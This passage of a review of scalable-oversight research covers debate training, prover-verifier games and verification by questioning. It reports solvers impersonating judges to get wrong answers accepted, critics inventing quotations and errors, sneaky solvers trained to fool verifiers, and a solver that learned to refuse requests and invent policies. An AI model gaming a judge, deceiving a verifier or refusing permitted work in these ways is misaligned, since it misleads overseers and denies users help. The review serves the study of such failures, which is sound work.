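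Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge saw only the solution. The other was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which gives a rough upper limit on what training with a judge's rewards could achieve.

### Accuracy and the judge's verdicts

On problems held out from training, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the lone judge, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with RLVR. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between the lone judge and RLVR:

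(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

That percentage is rough because both differences are small. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 73.7%, the share recovered would be 23%. If RLVR's were at its lower end, 75.9%, the share would be 66%. The researchers ran RLVR only once, the lone judge three times and debate four times. They calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the lone judge's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

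With the lone judge, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. This difference matters more than the peaks themselves, because the researchers found each peak by checking answers against the truth, which a developer can't do on tasks without labels. Such a developer wouldn't know when to stop training, and with a lone judge could easily end up with a worse solver than the one at the peak.

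The judge's verdicts followed the same pattern. When the judge worked alone, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between its verdicts and the truth fell steadily as the solver learned to get wrong answers accepted. With debate, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

The win rate can stay stable while both players improve at the same pace, so Kenton and colleagues matched each version of the solver against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The solver kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. They saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018, but they compared only versions up to 5% of training apart, so they could have missed a slower cycle.

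Training with debate was also slower and used more compute. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable, and only half of each batch improved the solver's answers.

### What the solver learned to write

When the solver was trained with a judge but no critic, it learned to write comments impersonating the judge, or a critic who had found nothing wrong. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

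In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunchtime the secretary has typed letter 8, and the solver must count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The solver reasoned that any of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities, and assumed that letter 9 would arrive as soon as the afternoon began. But letter 9 could arrive after the secretary has typed some of the older letters, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch. If *k* older letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, so the total across the 128 possibilities is 704.

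After its working, the solver wrote comments saying that the critic had found no flaws and the judge had called the logic clean, and added "Easy win". The judge repeated the solver's argument, including the unsupported assumption about letter 9, and accepted 128 as the answer.

Such habits spread easily from one problem to another. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from RLVR. Training on only a fifth of the problems reduced RLVR's results on new problems more than it reduced the lone judge's reward. They suggest that a judge may make the same mistakes across all problems, while a mathematical skill is useful on only some. If so, a few exploitable problems in a large training set could teach a solver to exploit the judge on every problem.

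In debate, the solver didn't develop these impersonations, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify. In one case, the solver was asked to minimise an expression and set one quantity to about 3.62. The critic pointed out that the quantity could never take that value. The judge checked this claim and rejected the answer.

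The critic also learned to quibble. It objected, for example, that a problem didn't say whether its numbers were real or complex. Such objections occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. In most runs the critic's prompt told it to act as an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end. A prompt telling the critic to argue against every solution led to the same behaviour, because in both cases the critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

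### Why the critic needed a word limit

Debate worked only after the researchers restricted the critic. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy then collapsed. When the critic always wins, the solver has little to learn from, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward.

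The critic has an advantage because it can choose its attack after reading the solution, while the solver has to prepare for attacks it hasn't seen. Kenton and colleagues see some value in this, since it forces the solver to be very convincing. But the critic also used the advantage for crude persuasion, writing in bold and capital letters and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

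Limiting the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words kept training stable, and accuracy peaked at similar levels under all three limits. The critic could still reason privately at any length. At 150 words it became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but the solver's accuracy held up.

The drawback is that a critic can't always explain a subtle error in 100 words. In a long proof, it might need that many just to restate the faulty step. The judge could then miss errors that a fuller critique would have made clear, and the solver would learn that such errors go unpenalized. This experiment probably hides much of that drawback because its problems are short. A limit that works for a competition problem might be far too tight for a research report or a large program, but a looser one would give the critic more room for rhetoric.

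Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. This makes their result less general than it appears from the main comparison. They found a level of restriction that worked for one judge, and they could check it against true answers. Developers training on a task without labels would have much less guidance in choosing that level.

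### A weaker judge

The judge in the main experiment could solve many of the problems itself. To see what happens when it can't, Kenton and colleagues turned off its private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. They compared the judge alone, debate with one critique, and debate with a critique and a rebuttal from the solver.

The judge working alone did worst and the debate with a rebuttal did best, both in the stability of the MCC and in the solver's accuracy. With the rebuttal, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and one critique. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at about the same rate, so the researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

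The transcripts are less encouraging, because the critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution or accused the solver of misreading the problem, and its valid criticisms were mostly of copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed when there was no rebuttal. It paid more attention to the mathematics when the solver could respond, even though the solver used bold text, capital letters and accusations of its own.

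A rebuttal made no difference with the standard judge, and Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals with untrained models. One explanation that fits all three results is that rebuttals help mainly against bluffs. If a critic invents a quotation, the solver can point out that it never wrote those words. An untrained critic free to agree with the solver should be less likely to invent one, and a stronger judge can check the quotation without the solver's help.

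### Prompts that ask for wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training could overcome a bad starting point. They told the solver to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Early in training it did so, though not always subtly. In one transcript it wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. In another, it found that every case in its calculation failed, then answered 1024 anyway.

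The solver gradually stopped following the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to roughly the same peak as with the normal prompt. The researchers think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. This also happened without a critic, so it was largely due to the training rewards rather than debate. Debate again led to a higher peak and more stable verdicts.

Another run used the weakened judge, and both players were told to mislead it. The critic was instructed to defend wrong answers and attack right ones. It made up arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge often accepted its claims. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the solver still reached about the same peak accuracy as in an ordinary debate.

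Getting a model to drop an instruction in its prompt is a mild test, because the model's parameters contained no tendency to deceive and the prompt included no reason to resist training. A model that had acquired such a tendency during earlier training might behave quite differently, and Kenton and colleagues leave that test for future work.

### Other changes that did not help

Some simpler changes failed to prevent hacking. In one, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it preferred and 0 to the other. A correct solution was meant to make the flaws in a wrong one more obvious, but the solver hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge who saw one solution at a time. Liu and colleagues observed a solver exploiting comparisons by adding false requirements to the user's request, chosen so that its own answer met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat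 these requirements as genuine and prefer that answer.

Kenton and colleagues also made a lone solver write its solution in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check each one. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. They suspect that the model put some of its effort into the format instead of the mathematics.

In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed a draw, or that used a frozen critic, did no better than the lone judge. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. This seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, where an ordinary critic raised accuracy on code and Lean and a stronger one added almost nothing. Both results may be right, because best-of-N only selects among answers the solver would have written anyway, while training gives the solver thousands of steps in which to learn what a frozen critic misses.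 But Kenton and colleagues give few details about the frozen critics in their preliminary experiments, so their conclusion needs a direct test.

### A critic that learned harsh objections

In July 2026, a month before Kenton and colleagues published their results, Lennie Wells and colleagues reported a similar experiment in which the judge did much worse. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or the Qwen model itself. In one version of the debate, the critic replied once to the solution. In another, the solver then wrote a rebuttal and the critic gave a final reply.

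The solver became more accurate in every run. With the weaker judge, debate did better than training against the judge alone but worse than RLVR. With the stronger judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could already distinguish right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

Meanwhile, the critic learned to attack every solution, including correct ones, which it described in strong and emotional language as incomplete or below the standard of a proof. When it had the last word, it often began by agreeing with the solver and then condemned the solution in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. After the first 50 training steps of this version, the Llama judge's accuracy dropped sharply, mainly because it rejected more correct answers. The Qwen judge moved in the same direction, but more slowly.

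A solver can improve while the judge gets worse, because the solver learns from differences between rewards and so can still learn from harsh verdicts. Suppose the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of correct answers and 95% of wrong ones. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 0.20 and wrong ones 0.05, so training still favours correct answers. Of 100 answers, 60 correct, the judge would accept 12 correct and 2 wrong. Its accuracy would be only 50%, but its MCC would be about 0.21, so its verdicts would still carry some information. Training would stop working only if the critic became so persuasive that the judge accepted correct answers no more often than wrong ones.

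The two experiments differ in many ways:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Difficulty | Solver starts slightly below 66% | Starting model had nearly mastered the problems, before the limit on its reasoning |
| Limit on the critique | 50, 100 or 150 words | 768 tokens, perhaps 500 to 600 words |
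| Last word | Critic; solver in the version with a rebuttal | Critic |
| Runs | Four with debate, three with the lone judge, one with RLVR | One random seed |
| Judge during training | MCC stable for much longer than with the lone judge | Rejected more and more correct answers |

Wells and colleagues mainly blame the critic's last-mover advantage and rewards that give it no reason to be honest. Both were also present in Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, where the critic spoke last and always gained from a rejection, so these two factors alone can't explain the difference.

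The length of the critiques is a more likely explanation. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, their critic also came to dominate the judge. The weakness of the Llama judge probably contributed too, since their critic easily swayed a weakened judge even with a word limit.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, so Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to make them harder. Some of the solver's improvement may therefore have come from learning to reason within that limit. Easy problems also leave the critic with fewer real errors to find. If nine in ten solutions are correct, a critic rewarded only for rejections has to invent an error most of the time to earn a reward.

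The two studies also measured the judge's performance differently. Wells and colleagues used accuracy, which drops sharply if the judge rejects correct answers and most answers in the set are correct. Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends less on the share of answers that are correct. The two measures could therefore give different impressions of the same judge.

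Wells and colleagues used only one seed, so it is hard to know how much of their result would recur in other runs. They also warn that they worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the lone judge, which may have exaggerated debate's advantage in accuracy. Nobody has yet changed the judge, the problems and the length limit one at a time to find out which matters most.

### Does the critic's honesty matter?

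Wells and colleagues propose penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at the same time. Whether these changes are worth making depends on what the developer wants from debate. Kenton and colleagues are willing to accept a lying critic as long as the solver's first answer is right, because they intend to use only that answer.

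The experiments so far give this view some support. Solvers improved despite spurious critiques in Wells and colleagues' runs, and they also improved in Kenton and colleagues' test with two misleading players. Making the critic honest might also be difficult. The critic learned only slowly when Kenton and colleagues used true answers to reward it for leading the judge to the right verdict.

The simplest reason to care anyway is that the solver adapts to whatever persuades the judge, including bad objections. This may do little harm on a mathematics problem, because the final answer is either right or wrong and the solver can't change it to please a critic. But an essay or a piece of advice has no single correct answer. If a critic can always win by calling an answer incomplete, the solver may learn to write long, defensive answers full of unnecessary qualifications.

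A more serious concern is that the solver and critic are the same model. Developers who discard the critic stop using its prompt but still deploy parameters trained by rewarding bluffs and invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because a model rewarded for bad behaviour on some tasks may learn to behave badly more generally. By the same reasoning, rewarding the model for deceiving a judge in one role might affect how it behaves in the other. They mention that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning and that separate models would double the memory needed, but they didn't test whether dishonesty spreads between roles.

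Some plans also need the critic after training. In the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, models debate the solver's work throughout deployment, and Kenton and colleagues suggest occasional debates during deployment to catch bad behaviour. In both plans, developers would act on the judge's verdicts, so a critic that gets good work rejected would make those verdicts much less useful.

It is also unclear how developers would notice a harmful critic on the tasks where debate is most needed. Both experiments used mathematics so that researchers could count correct answers. For tasks without ground truth, Kenton and colleagues suggest training with smaller models and measuring progress with a more powerful judge that is not used in training. Liu and colleagues did something similar with gpt-oss-120b, and the scores it gave rose as the solver learned to refuse requests and invent policies. A debate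 opponent might have exposed the trick, but nobody has tested this. Until someone does, developers would still need people to read a sample of the answers, and those people might also be fooled on the hardest tasks.

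## Prover-verifier games

In the debate experiments, the judge stayed frozen while the solver and critic adapted to it. A *prover-verifier game* also trains the judge, called the verifier, to tell right answers from wrong ones, while the solver learns to convince it. There is no critic, so the verifier has to find flaws itself. If training goes well, the solver learns to write arguments that a weaker model can check, because no other arguments convince the verifier.

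### Interactive proofs

The idea comes from *interactive proofs*, which Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 1985. A powerful but untrusted *prover* (the counterpart of the solver) tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power that a statement is true. The verifier can ask the prover questions and choose them at random.

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look the same to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A friend who can see the difference always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. Repeating the test therefore lets the colour-blind person check a claim they could not judge alone.

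The 1 in 1,024 limit holds whatever strategy the friend uses, so the test is sound in the strict sense. With enough rounds, interactive proofs with one prover can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class that debate reaches with two debaters. But a mathematician has to design the questions for each kind of problem, and nobody has a set of questions for deciding whether an essay or a large program is correct. Prover-verifier games are an attempt to have the two models learn a way of checking through training.

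### Why the verifier should commit first

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained small neural networks to play a prover-verifier game on yes-or-no questions in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded whenever the verifier outputs yes, even if the correct answer is no. Their incentives therefore align when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no.

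In one prover-verifier task, each image is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the verifier must decide whether the plus is blue. The verifier can see only part of the image, so it relies on the prover to send it a position to check. After training, the prover sent the position of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier checked that patch and answered no.

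Whether we can expect training to end this way depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits first, to the strategy that works best for it when the follower responds as well as it can.

If the verifier moves first, it can commit to outputting yes only if it finds a blue plus at the position it receives. The solver's best response is then to send the true position when there is one. When there isn't, no message helps the solver, so the verifier is always right. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits before it sees the particular question, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound ways of checking.

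If the solver commits to a strategy first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information. In Anil and colleagues' game, the solver's penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If half the images have a blue plus and the solver commits to pointing honestly, the verifier learns to rely on this and gives yes a probability of 99% when there is a blue plus and 1% when there isn't. The solver's average penalty is then (0.01 + 4.61) / 2, or 2.31. If the solver instead commits to sending the same message every time, a verifier that can't find the plus alone can do no better than giving yes a probability of 50%, and the penalty is 0.69. They call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people can't tell what is true.

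The solver does lead in the equilibrium that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed for prover-estimator debate, but that solver can choose its answer and gets a higher reward when the answer agrees with an accurate estimate. Here, the solver is always rewarded for a yes.

Two other arrangements also have flaws. If both players choose their strategies at the same time, the good outcome is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the solver and the solver sends nonsense, since neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If the verifier knows the question before it chooses a strategy, it can commit to the right answer without learning to check anything.

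Calculating how a follower will respond to each change in the leader takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues trained the networks with ordinary alternating updates. A verifier can be accurate during training just by recognising some quirk of the solver's messages that happens to go with wrong answers. To test for this, they froze the verifier and either kept training the solver or used a search algorithm to find the most persuasive message directly. On the images, the verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected practically every false one. A verifier trained with a solver that always tried to help accepted every false claim.

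The theorem guarantees soundness against every solver in the class it allows, but the tests cover only the messages that two attack methods could find. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that other convincing but wrong messages may exist that are harder to find.

### Helpful and sneaky solvers

Kirchner and colleagues turned this game into a method for training language models, and later studies mostly start from their design. They began with a problem in ordinary training. When they rewarded a solver only for correct final answers to grade-school math problems, it became accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible.

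In their game, a single model plays two roles under different prompts. As the *helpful* solver it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and as the *sneaky* solver it should write wrong ones that do. Training goes in rounds:

1. The researchers train a new verifier on solutions by the original solver and by the solvers from all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
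2. They freeze the verifier and train a new solver by reinforcement learning, giving it the helpful or the sneaky role at random for each problem.
3. They stop when the sneaky solver's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful solver's correct ones, and add the new solutions to the next verifier's training data.

The verifier and solver restart from their original parameters every round, so only the data carry over. They also train on separate halves of the problems.

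The verifier gives each solution a score, *V*, and learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Its loss on a pair is

−ln σ(*V*(right) − *V*(wrong)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*)),

plus a small penalty that keeps scores near zero. The loss is small when the right solution scores well above the wrong one.

The theory requires the solver's reward to meet two conditions. Any solution that fits the solver's role (right for the helpful solver, wrong for the sneaky one) must get a higher reward than any solution that doesn't. Among solutions that fit, those the verifier scores higher must get a higher reward. Kirchner and colleagues prove that with such a reward, an equilibrium in which the verifier leads is equivalent to completeness and soundness. The proof assumes that the solver can implement any function from problems to solutions, which no language model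 can do.

A slightly different reward worked best in practice. The researchers subtract the batch's average score from each solution's score. A solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1. One that scores above average gets its score as the reward if it fits the role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't.

In one of their problems, John spends three hours on three exams. The first takes 45 minutes and the second twice as long, so the third must take 45 minutes. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions the scores below, which already average zero. In real training each role has its own batch, but using the same four solutions for each role shows how the roles differ.

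| Solution | Verifier's score | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear: 180 − 45 − 90 = 45 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong, leaves out the first exam: 180 − 90 = 90 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right answer, garbled working | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong answer, garbled working | −1.6 | −1 | −1 |

Training makes the solver more likely to write the clear correct solution in its helpful role and the plausible wrong one in its sneaky role. The verifier's loss on those two solutions is −ln σ(0.6), or 0.44. Over many steps, the sneaky solver might find a more convincing way to leave out the first exam, which the verifier scores at 2.1. The same verifier's loss on the correct solution and this new wrong one would be −ln σ(−0.6), or 1.04. The next verifier trains on such wrong solutions and learns to score them lower.

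The table also shows that the practical reward violates the first condition. The helpful solver is penalised less for the plausible wrong solution (−0.9) than for the garbled correct one (−1). Kirchner and colleagues put convincingness first because a reward that met the condition worked worse. Under that reward, the two roles quickly began writing in different styles, and a very small model could tell which role had written a solution. A verifier trained on such data can learn to recognise the sneaky style without checking any arithmetic. Anil and colleagues had worried about this kind of "tell".

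### What the training changed

The verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked them with new solvers trained only to be sneaky. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the solver's *pretraining compute*, the computation used to train the original model. Attacks could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of that compute until the last of the five rounds. This is evidence of soundness only against three kinds of trained attacker.

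The verifier could be too small or too large. When it had a ten-thousandth of the solver's compute, training became unstable and produced weak, rambling solvers. A verifier as large as the solver didn't become more robust from round to round, possibly because a sneaky solver can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

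The helpful solver grew more accurate over the rounds, though its accuracy dipped towards the end of each one, perhaps because it shared its parameters with the sneaky solver. It never became as accurate as the solver trained only for correct answers. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of about 60% for the helpful solver and 80% for the solver trained only for correct answers. This loss of accuracy in exchange for solutions that are easier to check is called the *legibility tax*.

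Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 paid checkers 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgments. As training continued, people became slower and less accurate at judging solutions from the solver trained only for correctness. With the helpful solver, they became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics and solved fewer problems. The game therefore mostly preserved legibility that training only for correctness would have reduced.

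The result is still useful because the solver was not trained on human judgments. Length may explain part of the difference, since a checker with 45 seconds will struggle with any solution that works through the problem several times. The checkers also saw only problems to which the solver had given both right and wrong answers, which excluded about a third of the problems.

The study's abstract also reports that people became worse at judging the sneaky solver's work over the rounds. The evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten checkers, and the researchers themselves describe the pilot as potentially flawed. The checkers saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the trend.

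Kirchner and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether the sneaky role is needed. They trained a solver without roles, rewarding it only for a high score, and trained each new verifier on the solver's right and wrong solutions. The verifiers again became more robust to such solvers, but only sometimes to sneaky ones, and people found the solutions no easier to judge. The human data come from the same flawed pilot, so they don't settle the question.

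### Separating the answer from the explanation

The legibility tax may arise partly because Kirchner and colleagues' solver had to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier would read. They suggested letting one model reason freely and training another to turn the result into a clear argument. This would also avoid training the solver's reasoning to look good, which they feared might teach a model to hide its intentions.

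Kim and Lee built such a system in February 2026. They first trained a solver only to answer correctly, then froze it and trained a *translator* to rewrite its solutions. In the faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's answer and make the argument convincing. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier trains on the output of both roles, as before.

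The solver answered 57.0% of 1,024 test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. Kim and Lee's own version of the older game, trained on the same training problems, reached 22.3%, and the untrained model reached 9.6%.

The first two figures are close almost by design, because the translator earns reward for copying the solver's answer and did so in 99.8% of cases. This keeps the accuracy nearly the same whether or not the new text is easier to check. There is only limited evidence that it is easier. The sneaky translator needed more training steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, and the faithful translations became shorter and better organised, but no people tested them.

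The 22.3% also probably exaggerates the tax. It is far larger than the loss Kirchner and colleagues found, and Kim and Lee point out that their baseline couldn't reason before writing its proof, which might have separately lowered its accuracy. The solver and translator were 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models from 2023, and the verifier was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 2024. Current models usually reason privately before they write a visible solution, so they already partly separate solving a problem from explaining the solution.

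A translated argument doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable if the aim is only to know whether the answer is right, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on its source. Translated arguments would be a poor way to find out why a model did something. As in Anil and colleagues' work, Kim and Lee's theorem guarantees soundness against every possible argument at equilibrium, but two rounds of training on small models don't guarantee this.

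### Verifiers that ask questions

In these games, the solver sends one message and the verifier judges it. Classical interactive proofs get much of their power from the verifier's questions, so *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) has the verifier and solver exchange several messages before the verifier decides.

Hammond and Adam-Day also change what the verifier tries to minimise. Training normally minimises a language model's average error. Suppose a verifier judges 999 programs correctly but always accepts one faulty program. Its average error is 0.1%, but its worst-case error is 100%, because a solver can deceive it every time by submitting that program. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that if both players' rewards depend on the worst case, the approximate equilibria with the verifier leading are exactly the valid interactive proofs, which are sound against every solver.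 They also show that the link Anil and colleagues found between equilibria and valid proofs can fail when Anil and colleagues' restrictions on the players are relaxed.

Training on the worst case is hard because a developer has only a finite set of examples, which may not include the worst one. One remedy is to add a third player that searches for the questions on which the verifier does worst. Hammond and Adam-Day describe this option but used simpler training methods in their experiments.

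In the larger experiment, GPT-4o was the solver and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. They discussed whether Python programs met their specifications. GPT-4o-mini had planted a bug in half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the verifier was about 11% more accurate than one trained without a solver.

Some of that advantage came from a weak comparison. The researchers trained the lone verifier only on cases it had already judged correctly, and because it seldom accepted anything at first, it learned to reject too much. When they replaced some of its verdicts with the true ones during training, its accuracy rose a lot, while the accuracy of the question-and-answer versions changed little. The clearer benefit was that, with the improved training, the number of programs the verifier got wrong in all ten attempts fell in every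 version of the game. This is a rough measure of the worst case, and it covers only the solvers that the researchers trained. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method in its current form as a guarantee of safety.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) avoids the difficulty by not training the verifier. The solver, called a *self-proving model*, learns to produce proofs that a fixed checking program will accept. A person has written this program and proved it sound, meaning that it can't accept an argument for a wrong answer. Amit and colleagues trained a model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove that it was right. A proof that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21 could consist of the equation 5 × 105 − 2 × 252 = 21. The checker confirms that the equation holds and that 21 divides both numbers. Any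 number that divides both 252 and 105 must also divide 21, so no common divisor can be larger than 21.

Here soundness holds for every input and against every solver. Amit and colleagues require the model to give a correct answer and prove it only with high probability on a random input, so it may fail on some inputs, but the checker will then reject its answer. For safety, it is better to guarantee soundness on every input than to guarantee the model's success on every input. However, someone has to write the checker, which restricts the method to questions with a precise definition of a correct answer.

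### Withholding doubtful answers

A verifier's questions can also help decide which answers to trust, without any training. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, had one model answer a multiple-choice question and support its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model, usually a weaker one, could accept the case, reject it, or challenge the claim that looked weakest, for up to twelve turns. The system reported an answer only if the verifier accepted it and the first model had never changed it. It withheld the rest, which a developer could pass to a person or a stronger model.

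They used two sets of expert-level questions, GPQA Diamond in the sciences and the harder Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) across many subjects.

| Questions | Solver / verifier | Answers reported | Accuracy of reported answers | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
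| HLE | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

In the last row, the answers that the verifier accepted were less accurate than the ones it didn't accept. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the verifier's acceptance was no sign that an answer was correct. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. They describe this collapse as a warning that doesn't require ground truth. However, a developer needs the correct answers to calculate either group's accuracy, so they couldn't see the warning on a task without labels.

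A much simpler method is to accept an answer only if the model gives it every time it is asked. When Sonnet answered each GPQA question eight times, all eight answers agreed on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right. That is more accurate than the questioning in the first row at nearly the same coverage, but it took eight calls per question instead of about three. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by the same three researchers, reports different figures for the questioning (93.5% accuracy on 55% of the questions), so it is hard to say which method is better. The two methods seem to catch different errors. Answers that passed both the agreement test and the stricter version of the questioning were 96.3% accurate and covered 54% of the questions.

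The solvers in these experiments were trying to answer correctly. The later paper also tested deliberate deception by giving Sonnet the correct answers and telling it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these attempts, or 9.1% when the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model. In the ordinary GPQA runs, Haiku had accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes, or 14.9%. The numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because honest mistakes probably occur on harder questions, where the verifier is more likely to be confused too. A low success rate for deliberate lies therefore doesn't show that a verifier will catch honest mistakes.

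None of this establishes soundness against every solver, or even measures an average over many kinds of deception. The same paper does prove a strict result for a more formal procedure in which a person questions a model. Each check must have a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, and a single failed check rejects the claim. If a false claim passes each check at most half the time and the person makes no mistakes, five checks limit the chance of accepting it to 1 in 32, whatever the model says.

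Such limits are hard to obtain, and some are too weak to be practical. Suppose a model claims that a conference timetable meets 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two rooms at once. If one requirement fails, a random check has only a 1% chance of testing it. If the person checking is right 90% of the time, a timetable would have to pass more than 300 checks to bring the chance of accepting a faulty one below 5%, and a mistake in any of those checks could lead to a good timetable being rejected.

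### Errors the game doesn't reach

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier can only learn to reject the kinds of error in its training data. The solver's sneaky role is meant to supply the most dangerous errors, but the solver learns to produce whichever ones reinforcement learning rewards. If one trick works well enough, training puts little pressure on the solver to find others. Later rounds push it towards new tricks, but five rounds on grade-school problems are weak evidence of how many a long proof or a large program would need. A stronger solver might also produce errors that earlier ones could not, so a developer would have to repeat the attacks for each new model.

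Kirchner and colleagues label a solution by its final answer alone, so flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer counts as correct. For example, if a solution turns 16/64 into 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, the verifier learns to score it as correct and the helpful solver earns reward for writing it. This matters little in arithmetic, where bad reasoning usually gives a wrong number, but in a proof or a scientific argument, people often need to check the reasoning itself.

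Both roles also depend on known answers, since without them nobody can tell whether a sneaky solution is wrong. For research reports or legal advice, which lack such answers, a developer would have to hope that clear writing and careful checking carry over from other problems. Kirchner and colleagues think training on a wide range of subjects might achieve this, but they used only one dataset and didn't test the idea. They also suggest replacing the missing labels with signals such as agreement between several answers, but this would reward the solver for any mistake it makes consistently.

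## Rewarding critics and verifiers for finding flaws

A critic's reward has to depend on what it writes as well as on its verdict. This reward is hard to choose because a poor critic can do well under most of the obvious choices.

Suppose a program is meant to return the largest number in a list. It starts with a best value of 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number, so it wrongly returns 0 when every number is negative. The table gives the reward for five possible critiques under four designs.

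| Critique | Number of flaws reported | Correct verdict | Solver's revision is correct | Real flaws minus invented ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: it returns 0 if all the numbers are negative | 1 | 1 | Very likely 1 | 1 |
| Wrong: the same bug, plus three that don't exist | 4 | 1 | Probably 1 | −2 |
| Wrong: it fails if a number appears twice (false) | 1 | 1 | Probably 0 | −1 |
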